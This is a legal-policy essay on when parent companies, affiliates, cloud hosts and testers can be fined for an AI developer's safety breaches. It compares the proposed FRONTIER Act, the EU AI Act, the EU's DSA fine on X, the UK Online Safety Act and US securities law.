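Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would override state laws on frontier AI safety. In mid-September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with others in time for a floor vote in December.

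The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by revenue and spending on AI development. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A very large developer must also be continually assessed by a licensed private tester, which the bill calls an independent verification organization.

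The federal bill's definition of an affiliate omits direct control, apparently by accident. It covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by the other entity or shares a controller with it in the same way. The state laws cover control "directly or indirectly", words the federal bill leaves out. Read literally, the federal definition includes a parent that holds a developer's shares through a shell company but excludes one that holds the shares itself.

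In the hypothetical case, the parent owns its 90% directly, so its revenue and AI spending would not be counted. A developer with sixty employees is unlikely to have spent $1 billion by itself, so it would probably avoid the duties of a large developer. A court might read the definition more sensibly, but courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by copying three words from the state laws.

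The bill's ordinary fines apply only to developers, not to their parent companies, sister companies or cloud hosts. The fines reach $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Some apply to small frontier developers as well as large ones, unlike New York's main penalties.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (roughly, a risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). An order covers the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone else who, "with actual notice of the order", acts in concert with them. Anyone covered who violates the order can owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The wording on who is covered resembles the federal courts'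 rule on who must obey an injunction, so judges would have existing cases to draw on.

If the Secretary suspends the hypothetical developer's model and the cloud company keeps serving it to customers after receiving a copy of the order, the cloud company could owe $10 million a day, even though it does not control the developer and did not train the model. The government would not have to pierce a corporate veil, because the penalty would be for the cloud company's own violation of the order. To comply, the cloud company would only need to know which model the order covers and stop running it. It would not need to judge how carefully the developer had tested the model, which was the difficulty with host liability in the economic models.

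Affiliates get less protection than outsiders because the notice requirement covers only outsiders. As the bill is worded, the sister company could owe the fine for selling its office assistant even if nobody had told it about the order. That seems tolerable when the parent can quickly pass on the news, but it would be harsher for a joint venture that has little contact with the rest of the group.

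By the ninth day of defying an emergency order, a company could owe more in fines than the $80 million that made compliance cheaper in the earlier example. Anyone who wilfully directs a violation could also face up to ten years in prison. That could include the parent's head of products if she told the developer to ignore the order.

But an emergency order does not apply to earlier conduct. If the hypothetical developer sold its model for thirty days before the Secretary acted, it could owe up to $30 million for violating its framework, while the parent would owe nothing, even though the parent's executive had ordered the release. The Secretary must also find, at least preliminarily, that a catastrophe is imminent, and most safety breaches will fall well short of that.

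### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules depend on who counts as the "provider". Article 3 of the AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, as the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition does not mention affiliates but can include them. If the hypothetical parent commissioned the model from its subsidiary and sold it under the parent's brand, the parent would be a provider, subject to a provider's duties and fines.

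Similarly, a partner such as a distributor becomes the provider if it pays a developer to build a model and then sells it as its own product. The sister company that only builds an office assistant on the developer's model provides the assistant, which the Act calls an AI system, while the developer still provides the model. Under Article 25, a distributor also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, such as software that screens job applicants, or substantially modifies one.

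National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, which lets them fine importers, distributors and business users as well as providers. Each of these companies has its own duties. A distributor, for example, must check that a high-risk system carries the required safety marking. It can be fined for failing to check, but it does not owe the provider's fine.

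The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum fine only for providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Turnover counted | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
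|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion |

If a developer with a turnover of €2 billion belongs to a group with a turnover of €300 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million if only its own turnover counts, and up to €9 billion if the whole group's does. The higher figure equals four and a half years of the developer's sales. If the developer alone owed the fine, an amount near that maximum would bankrupt it unless the group decided to pay. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is 30% of a year's sales even if only its own turnover counts.

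Article 101 does not mention corporate groups, so it does not settle which figure is right. In the ILVA case, the Court of Justice used the whole group's turnover to set the maximum fine under the GDPR, and the Commission could argue for the same approach here. It could add that Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and that €60 million would do little to deter a group with sales of €300 billion.

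The wording of Article 101 gives a provider a strong argument against counting its group's turnover. The ILVA ruling depended on the term "undertaking", which Article 99 also uses when it sets fines as a percentage of turnover, but Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover. The provider could argue that the legislators knew how to include the group's turnover and chose not to. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine under Article 101, so it will probably decide the question the first time the Commission counts a group's turnover.

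The European Commission's procedural rules, adopted in July 2026, leave the matter open. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers access to models, the right to be heard and time limits, but does not mention turnover. Its provisions treat the provider as the company facing proceedings. Only the provider that receives the Commission's preliminary findings has the right to reply to them, and the Commission then has five years to fine a provider for conduct "carried out by that provider". To fine a parent directly, the Commission would have to show that the parent was also a provider, or persuade the Court to apply the competition-law approach to groups.

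When the Commission appoints an outside expert to test a model, the regulation requires it to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with any provider, and whether the two have had a contract in the past year. The regulation doesn't require it to consider corporate ties when it calculates a fine.

The European Commission can also order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is preliminary evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. Like an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, this works even when the developer has no money. However, the EU order is addressed only to the provider, and there is no equivalent of the $10 million daily fine for a cloud host that ignores an order.

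### Testers, hosts and distributors

Some proposals deliberately protect partners. The clearest example is the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which would bar lawsuits against a licensed verification organization for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would let a victim claim for death or serious physical injury by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the organization's wilful misconduct caused it.

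The bill also forbids testers to lie knowingly in their reports, but the penalty is loss of their licence, not a fine. The government would have to revoke a tester's licence if the models the tester had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the tester had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. For a small testing firm, losing its licence is probably a stronger threat than damages or fines it could never pay. Full liability might also leave developers with nobody willing to test their models. The bill's drafters seem alert to that risk, since they would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the supply of testers and the barriers to entry.

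In exchange, a tester that concludes a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The contractor in the hypothetical case might have to make such a referral if the developer were large enough. The Secretary could then issue an order that applied to the parent's whole group and to the cloud host. The tester would not be fined, but its report would expose the other companies to fines.

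The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute by former White House AI policy adviser Dean Ball, says that a court hearing a damages lawsuit over harm from an AI system should consider whether a company had "material control". This means both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change how the system worked in the case at hand. Merely passing on a model's output without shaping it does not establish material control. The test would help a distributor that resells access to a model more than a cloud host whose contract let it switch the model off. But the clause creates no defence or presumption, so a judge could consider it and still hold the distributor liable.

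A 2026 model bill on strict liability from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, exempts infrastructure providers and distributors. Because the exemption depends on the type of company, it would also protect a cloud company that finances a developer and sits in on its safety reviews, even though such a company would be more like a parent company in the economic models.

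### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law can attach duties to a model, usually because its training used a lot of computing power, or to a company, because of its size. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act do both. Ball's draft bases its main duties on company size. Any developer that, together with its affiliates, has spent $1 billion on frontier research in three years would have to publish a safety framework, however much computing power its models used. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach, known as entity-based regulation, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment.

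One argument for regulating developers by their spending, rather than models by the computing power used to train them, is that computing power is a weak measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a model that falls below a fixed threshold today may be more capable than one that exceeded it two years ago. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves between releases. It may use a model internally before releasing it, or guard the model's files badly, and a rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would miss both. A developer would also find it harder to get its spending below a threshold than to do so with the size of a single training run, and a high spending threshold exempts start-ups.

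A small company can build a dangerous model. A developer that spends $900 million falls outside Ball's rule on safety frameworks whatever its models can do, and efficiency gains make it more likely over time that such a developer could build a dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds every two years in light of these gains, but would only let them raise the thresholds. If cheaper training made small developers dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to include them.

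A law that regulates companies also needs a rule on affiliates. Without one, a group could split its research among several subsidiaries and keep each one's spending under $1 billion. Ball closes that gap by defining control broadly. One company controls another if it has "25 percent or more of voting interests", can appoint most of the board, or otherwise has a controlling influence. The state laws set no such percentage, so Ball's test is easier to apply and will sometimes include a minority investor that does not run the developer.

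A developer's affiliates can also include its competitors. Ball's draft requires a developer to publish a document on how its models should behave if the developer and its affiliates have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use its products. Suppose a cloud company holds 25% of the votes in each of two rival developers, and each has 15 million such users and products that minors might use. Under Ball's definition, the cloud company controls both developers, which makes them affiliates of each other. Their combined 30 million users mean that both must publish the document. That is a modest burden, and the developers may deserve it. But if a legislature used the same definition to decide who owes a fine, each developer would have to pay for the safety breaches of a competitor whose decisions it cannot influence.

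## Control: when a parent or owner pays for its subsidiary's breach

A law that makes a parent company pay for its subsidiary's breach has to define control and decide who must prove it. AI laws mostly define an affiliate by whether one company has the power to direct another. Under EU competition law, a parent is liable only if it used that power, but there is a presumption that it did if it owned all the shares. The EU's courts developed this rule to make parents pay cartel fines. In December 2025 the European Commission applied it to the social network X, fining the parent of an AI developer and Elon Musk personally.

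### How EU competition law makes a parent liable

EU competition law applies to "undertakings", meaning anyone who carries on an economic activity, whatever their legal form. Several companies count as one undertaking if they form a single economic unit, and when one of them joins a cartel, the whole unit has broken the law. The unit is not a legal person, so the Commission fines particular companies within it and can make them jointly and severally liable.

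A parent and its subsidiary form a single economic unit when the parent exercises decisive influence, meaning that the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions on all important matters instead of deciding its own conduct on the market. Courts look at who chooses the directors, who approves the budget and business plan, whether the same managers work for both companies, and what the subsidiary must report to the parent. The parent need not have ordered the cartel or known about it.

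Most of the evidence of influence sits in the parent's own files. The Court of Justice dealt with that difficulty in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009). Subsidiaries of Akzo Nobel, a Dutch chemicals group, had joined a cartel in an animal-feed additive, and the Commission had fined them and their parent €20.99 million jointly. The parent replied that it set only broad strategy and left commercial decisions to its business units. The Court upheld the fine and set out a presumption that works in four steps:

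1. The Commission proves that a subsidiary broke the rules.
2. It proves that the parent owned all of the subsidiary at the time, directly or through other companies.
3. A sole owner is able to exercise decisive influence, so the Court presumes that it did.
4. Unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acted independently, the Commission may demand the whole fine from either company.

The burden of proof matters most when the subsidiary cannot pay the full penalty. In the hypothetical case, the developer owes $30 million and has $3 million. If a regulator had to prove that the parent ran the developer, and succeeded one time in three, the parent would pay an average of $9 million, a third of the $27 million shortfall. If the law presumed control and the parent could disprove it one time in ten, the parent would pay an average of $24.3 million.

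The hypothetical parent owns only 90% of the developer. EU courts have extended the presumption to parents that owned almost all of a subsidiary, but they have never fixed a percentage, so 90% is a borderline case. The regulator might not need the presumption, because the parent's head of products ordered the release, which is direct evidence of influence.

### Rebutting the presumption

Parents have rarely rebutted this presumption. Portielje, a Dutch foundation, succeeded at first. It held nearly all the shares in Gosselin, a Belgian removals company that had joined a cartel. In 2011 the EU's General Court, which first hears challenges to the Commission's fines, accepted that the foundation had exercised no influence over Gosselin, partly because the foundation's board had not formally met until after the cartel ended. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in 2013, reasoning that a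 parent can influence a subsidiary without taking formal decisions, for instance through people who sit on both boards, as some of Portielje's directors did.

In 2011, the Court of Justice cancelled the fine imposed on Elf Aquitaine, a French oil company, for a chemicals cartel, because the Commission had not properly explained why it rejected the company's evidence that its subsidiary was independent. The Court did not find that the subsidiary was in fact independent.

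The presumption is hard to rebut because the parent has to prove that it left its power unused for years. Most owners choose directors and approve budgets. Under *Bestfoods*, an American parent can do both without becoming liable, but in the EU the same acts are evidence of control.

An investor that wants only a financial return may still be liable for its subsidiary's breach. In 2005 a Goldman Sachs fund bought Prysmian, an Italian member of a cartel in high-voltage power cables. Goldman soon sold some of its shares to other investors but kept all the votes until Prysmian's stock-market listing in 2007. The Commission later made the bank jointly liable for €37.3 million of Prysmian's fine. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that holding all the votes triggers the presumption even if the parent does not hold all the shares.

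For the period after the listing, the Commission could not rely on the presumption and had to point to facts such as the directors Goldman had appointed to Prysmian's board. Goldman argued that it was a purely financial investor, but the courts apply that description only to investors that stay out of management altogether. A venture fund that takes 100% of the votes in an AI developer, picks the board and waits for a sale would be in much the same position as Goldman.

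### When a subsidiary pays for its parent

EU law can also make a subsidiary liable for its parent's breach, but only under an additional condition. After the Commission fined Daimler for its part in a truck cartel, Sumal, a Spanish company that had bought two Mercedes trucks, sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary for damages, although the Commission had not fined the subsidiary. In 2021 the Court of Justice allowed such claims if the subsidiary belongs to the same economic unit as the parent and its business has a specific link to the subject of the cartel. A subsidiary that sold the trucks could meet the second condition.

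The extra condition makes sense because a parent can usually stop its subsidiary from breaking the law, while a subsidiary can rarely stop its parent. Without the link, a hotel company could owe the fine for a chemical company's part in a cartel because the same conglomerate owned both.

If an AI law copied the *Sumal* test for sister companies, the seller of the office assistant would probably be liable, because its product runs on the model that the developer should not have released. That link to the breach depends on what the seller sells rather than what it did, so it could owe the fine without having had any say in the release.

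### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) divides the fine between three breaches. X sold "verified" checkmarks that misled users about who was behind an account (€45 million), kept an archive of advertisements that was hard to search (€35 million), and obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data (€40 million).

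The DSA puts these duties on the "provider" of a platform but does not define the word, so the Commission had to decide who X's provider was. X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, runs the service in the EU. X Corp. owns the Dublin company through two other companies, and X Holdings Corp. owns X Corp. Since March 2025 all of them have belonged to X.AI Holdings, which also owns X.AI Corp., the developer of the Grok chatbot. Musk controls X.AI Holdings.

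In July 2024, before that reorganisation, the Commission took a much wider view, provisionally treating Musk and every company he controlled as the provider of X. It called them the "Musk Group". The Irish company had told the Commission that Musk also controlled the rocket maker SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, the brain-implant firm Neuralink and X.AI Corporation. The Commission sent its preliminary findings only to the Irish company, X Holdings and Musk.

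X Holdings and the Irish company replied with three arguments; Musk did not reply.

The two companies first relied on the Commission's 2023 decision designating X as a very large online platform. The Commission had addressed it only to the Irish company, and under the EU treaties a decision binds only those to whom it is addressed. The companies added that the legislators had chosen the word "provider" in the DSA, not "undertaking", and that the Commission had itself used the Irish company's accounts to set X's supervisory fee.

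They also argued that a provider is whoever actually provides the service. SpaceX and the other companies worked in unrelated markets, and the Commission had not asked them about their shareholders. Finally, they relied on *Sumal* to argue that the Commission could not treat the group as one economic unit, because it had not shown any specific link between the breaches and the businesses of the wider group.

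The European Commission replied that the 2023 decision had designated a service, not a company. It said it had written to the Irish company as X's main establishment in the EU, when it had no power to investigate who else was involved, and had sent copies to X Corp. and X Holdings. It added that the supervisory fee was based on X Corp.'s accounts and was not a punishment, so the fee did not determine who owed a fine.

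The Commission based its interpretation of "provider" on the purpose of the law. It argued that a subsidiary often cannot comply by itself because its parent decides how the platform works, so the duties must bind whoever makes those decisions, whatever the group's legal structure. On this reading, a provider is any economic unit that offers the service, and it can include several companies and even a controlling shareholder.

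The Commission answered that the extra link in *Sumal* is required only when a subsidiary is held liable for its parent, whereas the Commission was holding owners liable for a company below them. It cited *Skanska* (2019) as confirmation that an owner's liability for its subsidiary needs no such link, but that case gives only weak support. The Court of Justice had let a Finnish city claim damages from companies that had bought members of an asphalt cartel, dissolved them and carried on their business, so the case concerned successors more than parents. *Akzo Nobel* helps the Commission more, since the Court there asked only whether the parent controlled the subsidiary.

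The Commission then applied the *Akzo Nobel* presumption to the chain of companies, in which each owned 100% of the next. For Musk, it relied on his control of X.AI Holdings, the terms on which he had bought Twitter, an American court order that described him as its chairman and sole director, and his own posts. He had personally announced the new checkmarks in November 2022. A February 2023 post suggested that he had taken part in the decision to end free access to X's data, which researchers had used.

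The Commission held the Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk jointly and severally liable. It dropped SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company from its initial list without giving a reason, but its final definition covers only units that provide the service, and none of the three does. It did not fine X Corp., although that company sits in the middle of the chain. The Commission says it may choose which members of an economic unit to fine.

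The posts that the Commission used to prove Musk's influence concern the checkmarks and access to data, but none mentions the advertising archive. If the Commission had to prove that he influenced each breach, its case would be strong for €85 million of the fine and weak for the other €35 million. It did not need to prove this, because decisive influence covers the subsidiary's business as a whole.

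### Four debtors and a modest fine

In the ILVA case, the group's revenue raised the maximum fine, but only the subsidiary owed the fine. In the X case, by contrast, four parties owe the fine, but the Commission did not calculate it as a share of anyone's revenue. It set the three amounts by weighing how serious the breaches were, how long they had lasted and what would deter a group of that size, and reduced them because this was the first such decision under the DSA.

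Turnover mattered mainly for the maximum fine, which is 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover. The European Commission thought it should count the turnover of the whole unit Musk controlled, but X would not supply the figure. The Commission instead checked the fines against the turnover of X Holdings and found that all three together were below 6% of it. X Holdings must therefore have had a turnover of at least €2 billion in 2024.

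The Commission's reasoning may not apply to AI developers. It was able to read "provider" broadly because the DSA doesn't define the word and expressly links turnover to the competition-law concept of an undertaking. The EU AI Act does define "provider", and its rule on fines for general-purpose models doesn't link turnover to that concept. A court could therefore uphold the X decision but reject the same argument about an AI developer's parent.

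### The challenge by X.AI Holdings

The owners have challenged the fine in the General Court, which registered three cases on 16 February 2026: one by Musk, one by X.AI Holdings, and one by X Holdings and the Irish company together (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026, *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*).

X.AI Holdings makes the most extensive arguments about control. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (EUR-Lex, 2026) summarises its eight pleas, three of which dispute its place on the list. The company argues that the Commission never designated it as a provider, that "provider" does not cover everyone connected to a platform by shareholdings, and that the single-economic-unit doctrine does not apply to the DSA. It calls the doctrine an exception to the principles of property, personal liability and the presumption of innocence, and says only the legislature could extend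 it. It also argues that, even if the doctrine did apply, the Commission failed to prove that the four parties form a single unit, and nobody had misused the corporate form.

In another plea, X.AI Holdings says that the Commission fined it without first notifying it of the objections, relied on undisclosed evidence, and refused it full access to the file. The company disputes the breaches themselves in three pleas and the fine in the last, partly because the fine covers a period before X.AI Holdings existed.

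That last complaint looks strong. The breaches began on 28 August 2023 and had lasted at least 27 months when the Commission issued the fine. X.AI Holdings became the parent on 28 March 2025, about 19 months after the breaches began, but the Commission made it liable for the whole sum. In the earlier power-cables case, the Commission had divided Prysmian's fine by period, so that Goldman shared liability for the years when it owned Prysmian and Pirelli for the years before.

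The Commission could answer that Musk controlled X throughout and should not be able to shrink the list of debtors by putting a new company on top of the old ones. That argument supports keeping Musk and X Holdings liable for the early months, but it does not obviously justify charging the new company for that period.

The complaint about notice also has some merit. In July 2024 the Commission sent its objections to three parties, but not to X.AI Holdings. In competition cases, including *Akzo Nobel*, the Court of Justice has required the Commission to address its objections to each legal person it may fine. X.AI Holdings could win on either ground without changing the rule that parents are liable for their subsidiaries' breaches, and the other three debtors would still owe the fine.

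On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to intervene on the owners' side in Musk's case and in the one brought by X Holdings and the Irish company, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The US government objects that the Commission is reaching companies outside its territory and ignoring the corporate veil, and says the decision implicated American companies with no connection to the platform.

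The Commission used turnover to check the fine against the maximum, so the US Department of Justice's description of the fine as based on the turnover of the group that Musk controls is also misleading. The complaint about unconnected companies fits the "Musk Group" of 2024 better than the final decision, which fines neither SpaceX nor Neuralink. But the complaint has some basis, because the Commission still wanted to count the whole group's turnover when calculating the maximum.

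The General Court has not yet ruled. A Commission spokesman said the Commission is ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, so a final ruling may take years.

Other regulators are already using the decision. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its own DSA investigation into X's complaints system and notified X Holdings and Musk as well as the Irish company. The two owners asked the Irish High Court to stop it, arguing that the regulator first had to prove that they were providers of X. The judge refused, citing the Commission's decision, as The Journal's *Elon Musk and X lose High Court bid* reports. He decided only that the regulator could begin investigating, not that the owners would have to pay.

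The next test may involve an AI product. On 26 January 2026 the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Users had asked the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the investigation as unresolved. If the Commission fines X and uses the same list, the parent of the company that trained Grok will owe a penalty over the chatbot's risks, although the penalty will enforce a platform's duty rather than a developer's.

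### The British rule

Schedule 15 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out who else can be held liable for a provider's penalty for breaking the rules on harmful online content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can make a parent company jointly and severally liable for its subsidiary's penalty without proving that the parent was involved in the breach. It can do the same to individuals who control a provider, which would include someone in Musk's position.

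The schedule's tests of control come from company law. Roughly, a company is a parent if it holds most of the votes in another company, can appoint or remove most of its board, has a right to direct it under the subsidiary's constitution or a contract, controls most of the votes through an agreement with other shareholders, or dominates it in practice. Under the Act, the right to direct concerns the subsidiary's policies on complying with the online safety rules. A parent with a contractual right to set the subsidiary's safety policy can therefore count as a controller even if it does not direct prices or products. An AI law could use this test unchanged.

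Ofcom cannot penalise an owner whose only link to a company is a majority of the votes if the owner shows that it meets none of the other tests. For example, an investor could avoid a penalty if it has 60% of the votes in a developer, but the founders have a permanent right to choose most of the directors and the investor cannot direct the business in any other way. This exception will help few owners, because an ordinary 60% shareholder can normally vote the directors out.

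Subsidiaries and sister companies get more protection, because Ofcom can penalise them only if their acts or omissions contributed to the failure. Under this rule, a regulator could penalise a sister company that ran the group's security monitoring and ignored an alarm, but not the seller of the office assistant, which merely sold a product that used the model. The British rule depends on what the sister company did, which is a better reason for making it pay than what it sells, the test in *Sumal*.

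Ofcom may also choose to penalise the provider alone. Before it makes anyone else jointly liable, it must hear their views on whether that would be appropriate. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to publish the factors it will consider. This process gives parents a chance to explain themselves, but makes it somewhat less certain when they will have to pay.

### Good faith in American securities law

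American securities law is more lenient toward owners than either European rule. Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes anyone who controls a violator jointly and severally liable with it, unless the controller "acted in good faith" and did not induce the violation. Defrauded investors have long relied on this section, and since 2010 the statute has expressly allowed the SEC to do so too. The SEC defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means.

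American appeals courts disagree about what the plaintiff has to prove, so a parent's liability may depend on where it is sued. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, the plaintiff has to prove only the underlying violation and the defendant's control, and the defendant must then prove good faith. In the Second Circuit, which includes New York, the plaintiff must also show that the defendant was in some meaningful sense a culpable participant.

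In 2009 the SEC used the section against two executives of Nature's Sunshine Products, a supplements company, over improper payments by its Brazilian subsidiary. It alleged that they had failed to supervise the staff responsible, but not that they had known about the payments. Each settled for $25,000, so no court decided whether they had acted in good faith.

Congress required the SEC to prove more when it created a penalty for insider trading. If an employee trades on inside information, the SEC can fine the employer for failing to control him, but only if it shows that the employer knew he was likely to do so, or recklessly disregarded that risk, and failed to take appropriate steps. The general rule on controllers does not apply to that penalty. So even in American law, which presumes nothing from 100% ownership, legislators have been more reluctant to make controllers pay a fine than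 to make them compensate victims.

A good-faith defence does less harm when it applies to fines than when it applies to damages. Excusing a careful parent from damages leaves the victim to bear the loss, whereas excusing it from a fine only deprives the treasury of money, and the fine was only meant to encourage care that the parent had already taken. It is difficult, however, to tell careful parents from those that merely have extensive written policies. The defence should cover a parent that gave the developer's safety staff access to its board and acted on what they reported, but not one that only circulated a code of conduct each year.

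### Three difficult owners

The three rules lead to different results for some kinds of owner. None of them covers AI safety fines, so the table applies them by analogy.

| Owner | EU decisive influence | UK Schedule 15 | US control-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent of a wholly owned lab that runs itself | Liable unless it proves the lab's independence | Ofcom may add it | Probably a controller, but can plead good faith |
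| Charity with all the votes and few assets | Liable unless it proves the lab's independence | Ofcom may add it | Probably a controller, but can plead good faith |
| 27% shareholder with a veto | Liable only if the regulator proves actual influence | Probably safe unless it dominates the lab | Depends on whether it can direct management |

A parent that bought an independent lab, promised the founders that it would not interfere, and kept the promise deserves the most sympathy. To avoid liability under the EU rule, it would have to show that the lab set its own strategy and budget as well as its safety policy. That seems right in most cases, because a parent can leave the safety team alone and still set a revenue target that the lab can meet only by releasing a model before the tests are finished.

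If the parent really was uninvolved in running the subsidiary, the case for making it pay is weaker, but it still exists. A rule that punishes only involved parents gives the others a reason not to monitor their subsidiaries, much as the *Fleet Factors* test gave American banks a reason not to monitor their borrowers. A sole owner that expects to be liable either way has no such reason to avoid reading the test reports.

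Suppose a charity holds all the votes in a lab and appoints its board, while outside investors hold non-voting shares and receive most of the profit. Under the *Goldman Sachs* ruling, the charity's votes would trigger the EU presumption, and *Portielje* suggests that being a foundation is no defence. If liability should follow control, this is the correct result, because the charity can replace a board that ignores safety findings.

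Making the charity liable may achieve very little, though. If its main asset is its stake in the lab, a fine large enough to bankrupt the lab already destroys most of what the charity has. Liability would add only the charity's remaining funds, which donors gave for some other purpose. The investors, who have the money and the larger interest in an early release, would still lose no more than their shares. A lawmaker who wants to make them liable needs a basis other than control.

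The 27% shareholder is a harder case, because its veto lets it block decisions but not make them. EU courts don't presume that minority owners have control, but they do sometimes hold them liable. In *Fuji Electric* (2011), the General Court upheld the liability of a company with 30% of a joint venture, because it had more say over the business than a minority investor needs to protect its investment. A veto over the sale of the company or the issue of new shares is ordinary protection, while a veto over the budget or the choice of chief executive comes much closer to control.

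If the shareholder's veto covers the release of new models, the shareholder could have blocked the dangerous one, so it seems fair to ask why it did not. But if the veto alone made the shareholder liable, investors would stop asking for such vetoes, and labs would lose an outside check on their releases. Liability could instead depend on whether the shareholder had seen the contractor's finding. The shareholder would then prefer not to see it, unless the law also required labs to send their test results to anyone with a veto. Ball's 25% threshold doesn't depend on what the shareholder has seen, so it would be a poor test here.

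### Personal responsibility and the presumption of innocence

X.AI Holdings objects that the EU doctrine punishes one person for another's act. The Court of Justice usually replies that the parent is part of the undertaking, or economic unit, that broke the law, and so answers for its own breach. This reasoning is rather circular. The European Commission accepts that it can address a decision only to the legal persons in an economic unit, not to the unit itself. The concept of the unit serves to extend liability from one of those persons to another, so it cannot also justify extending it.

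A better justification is that the parent had the power to prevent the breach and usually stood to gain from the subsidiary's business. Employers pay for their employees' negligence on similar grounds, and few people think this violates personal responsibility. But those payments are compensation, whereas a fine also expresses blame, and a parent that did everything it reasonably could to prevent the breach does not deserve blame merely for being the owner. The American good-faith defence answers this objection, while under the EU doctrine a parent can avoid liability by proving that it had no influence over the subsidiary, but not by proving that it used its influence well.

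The presumption of innocence raises a narrower problem, because it normally requires the accuser to prove its case. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed some presumptions against the accused. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man had collected a trunk at a Paris airport that turned out to contain cannabis, and French customs law presumed that anyone who possessed smuggled goods was responsible for them. The court accepted the presumption because he could still defend himself, but said that states must keep such rules within reasonable limits.

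The *Akzo Nobel* presumption is easier to defend than that one. It presumes only that a sole owner ran its subsidiary, which is usually true, and the owner has the documents that would show otherwise. The Commission still has to prove the breach. Critics reply that a presumption hardly anyone rebuts is really a rule. The Court of Justice has answered that a presumption can be difficult to rebut without being irrebuttable. That is correct, but if parents of truly independent subsidiaries almost never rebut it, the critics have a point, and a legislature would do better to say openly that sole owners must pay.

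The owners' best argument is probably legality, the principle that people should be able to tell from the law that they might be fined. Judges built the doctrine on the word "undertaking", and X.AI Holdings is right that the DSA puts its duties on a "provider". The British schedule avoids this objection by expressly listing parents, subsidiaries, sister companies and controlling individuals. A similar list would be easy to draft for AI laws.

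Easterbrook and Fischel's arguments for limited liability are stronger for individual owners than for corporate parents, because an individual would have to pay the fine from personal assets. He could lose his house, and a start-up founder's wealth may consist almost entirely of shares in the developer. But limited liability mainly protects distant investors, and a founder who controls the votes can stop a release.

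## Knowledge and assistance: when a partner answers for the developer's breach

A regulator can rarely penalize a developer's partners on the basis of control, because a cloud host, distributor or testing contractor usually has a contract with the developer but no say in how the developer runs its business. The usual reason for penalizing such a company is that it helped with the breach and knew what it was helping with. In the hypothetical case, the cloud company's engineers put the model online after reading the contractor's finding. A law that penalizes partners for this reason has to define what the partner must have known, what it must have done, and who has to prove it.

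### What the partner knew

A partner has actual knowledge if its people knew the facts that constituted the breach. It is reckless if they knew of a serious risk of a breach and went ahead without checking. It "should have known" if nobody was aware but a reasonable company in its position would have been. The cloud company's engineers had read the finding, so the company had actual knowledge. If they had heard only that the contractor was alarmed and had not asked why, it would have been reckless. If the finding had sat unread in a folder the developer shared with them, a regulator could say only that the company should have known.

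American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said a company is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact very probably exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A host that told the developer to stop sending test reports because it expected bad news would probably qualify, but one that had never asked for any reports would not.

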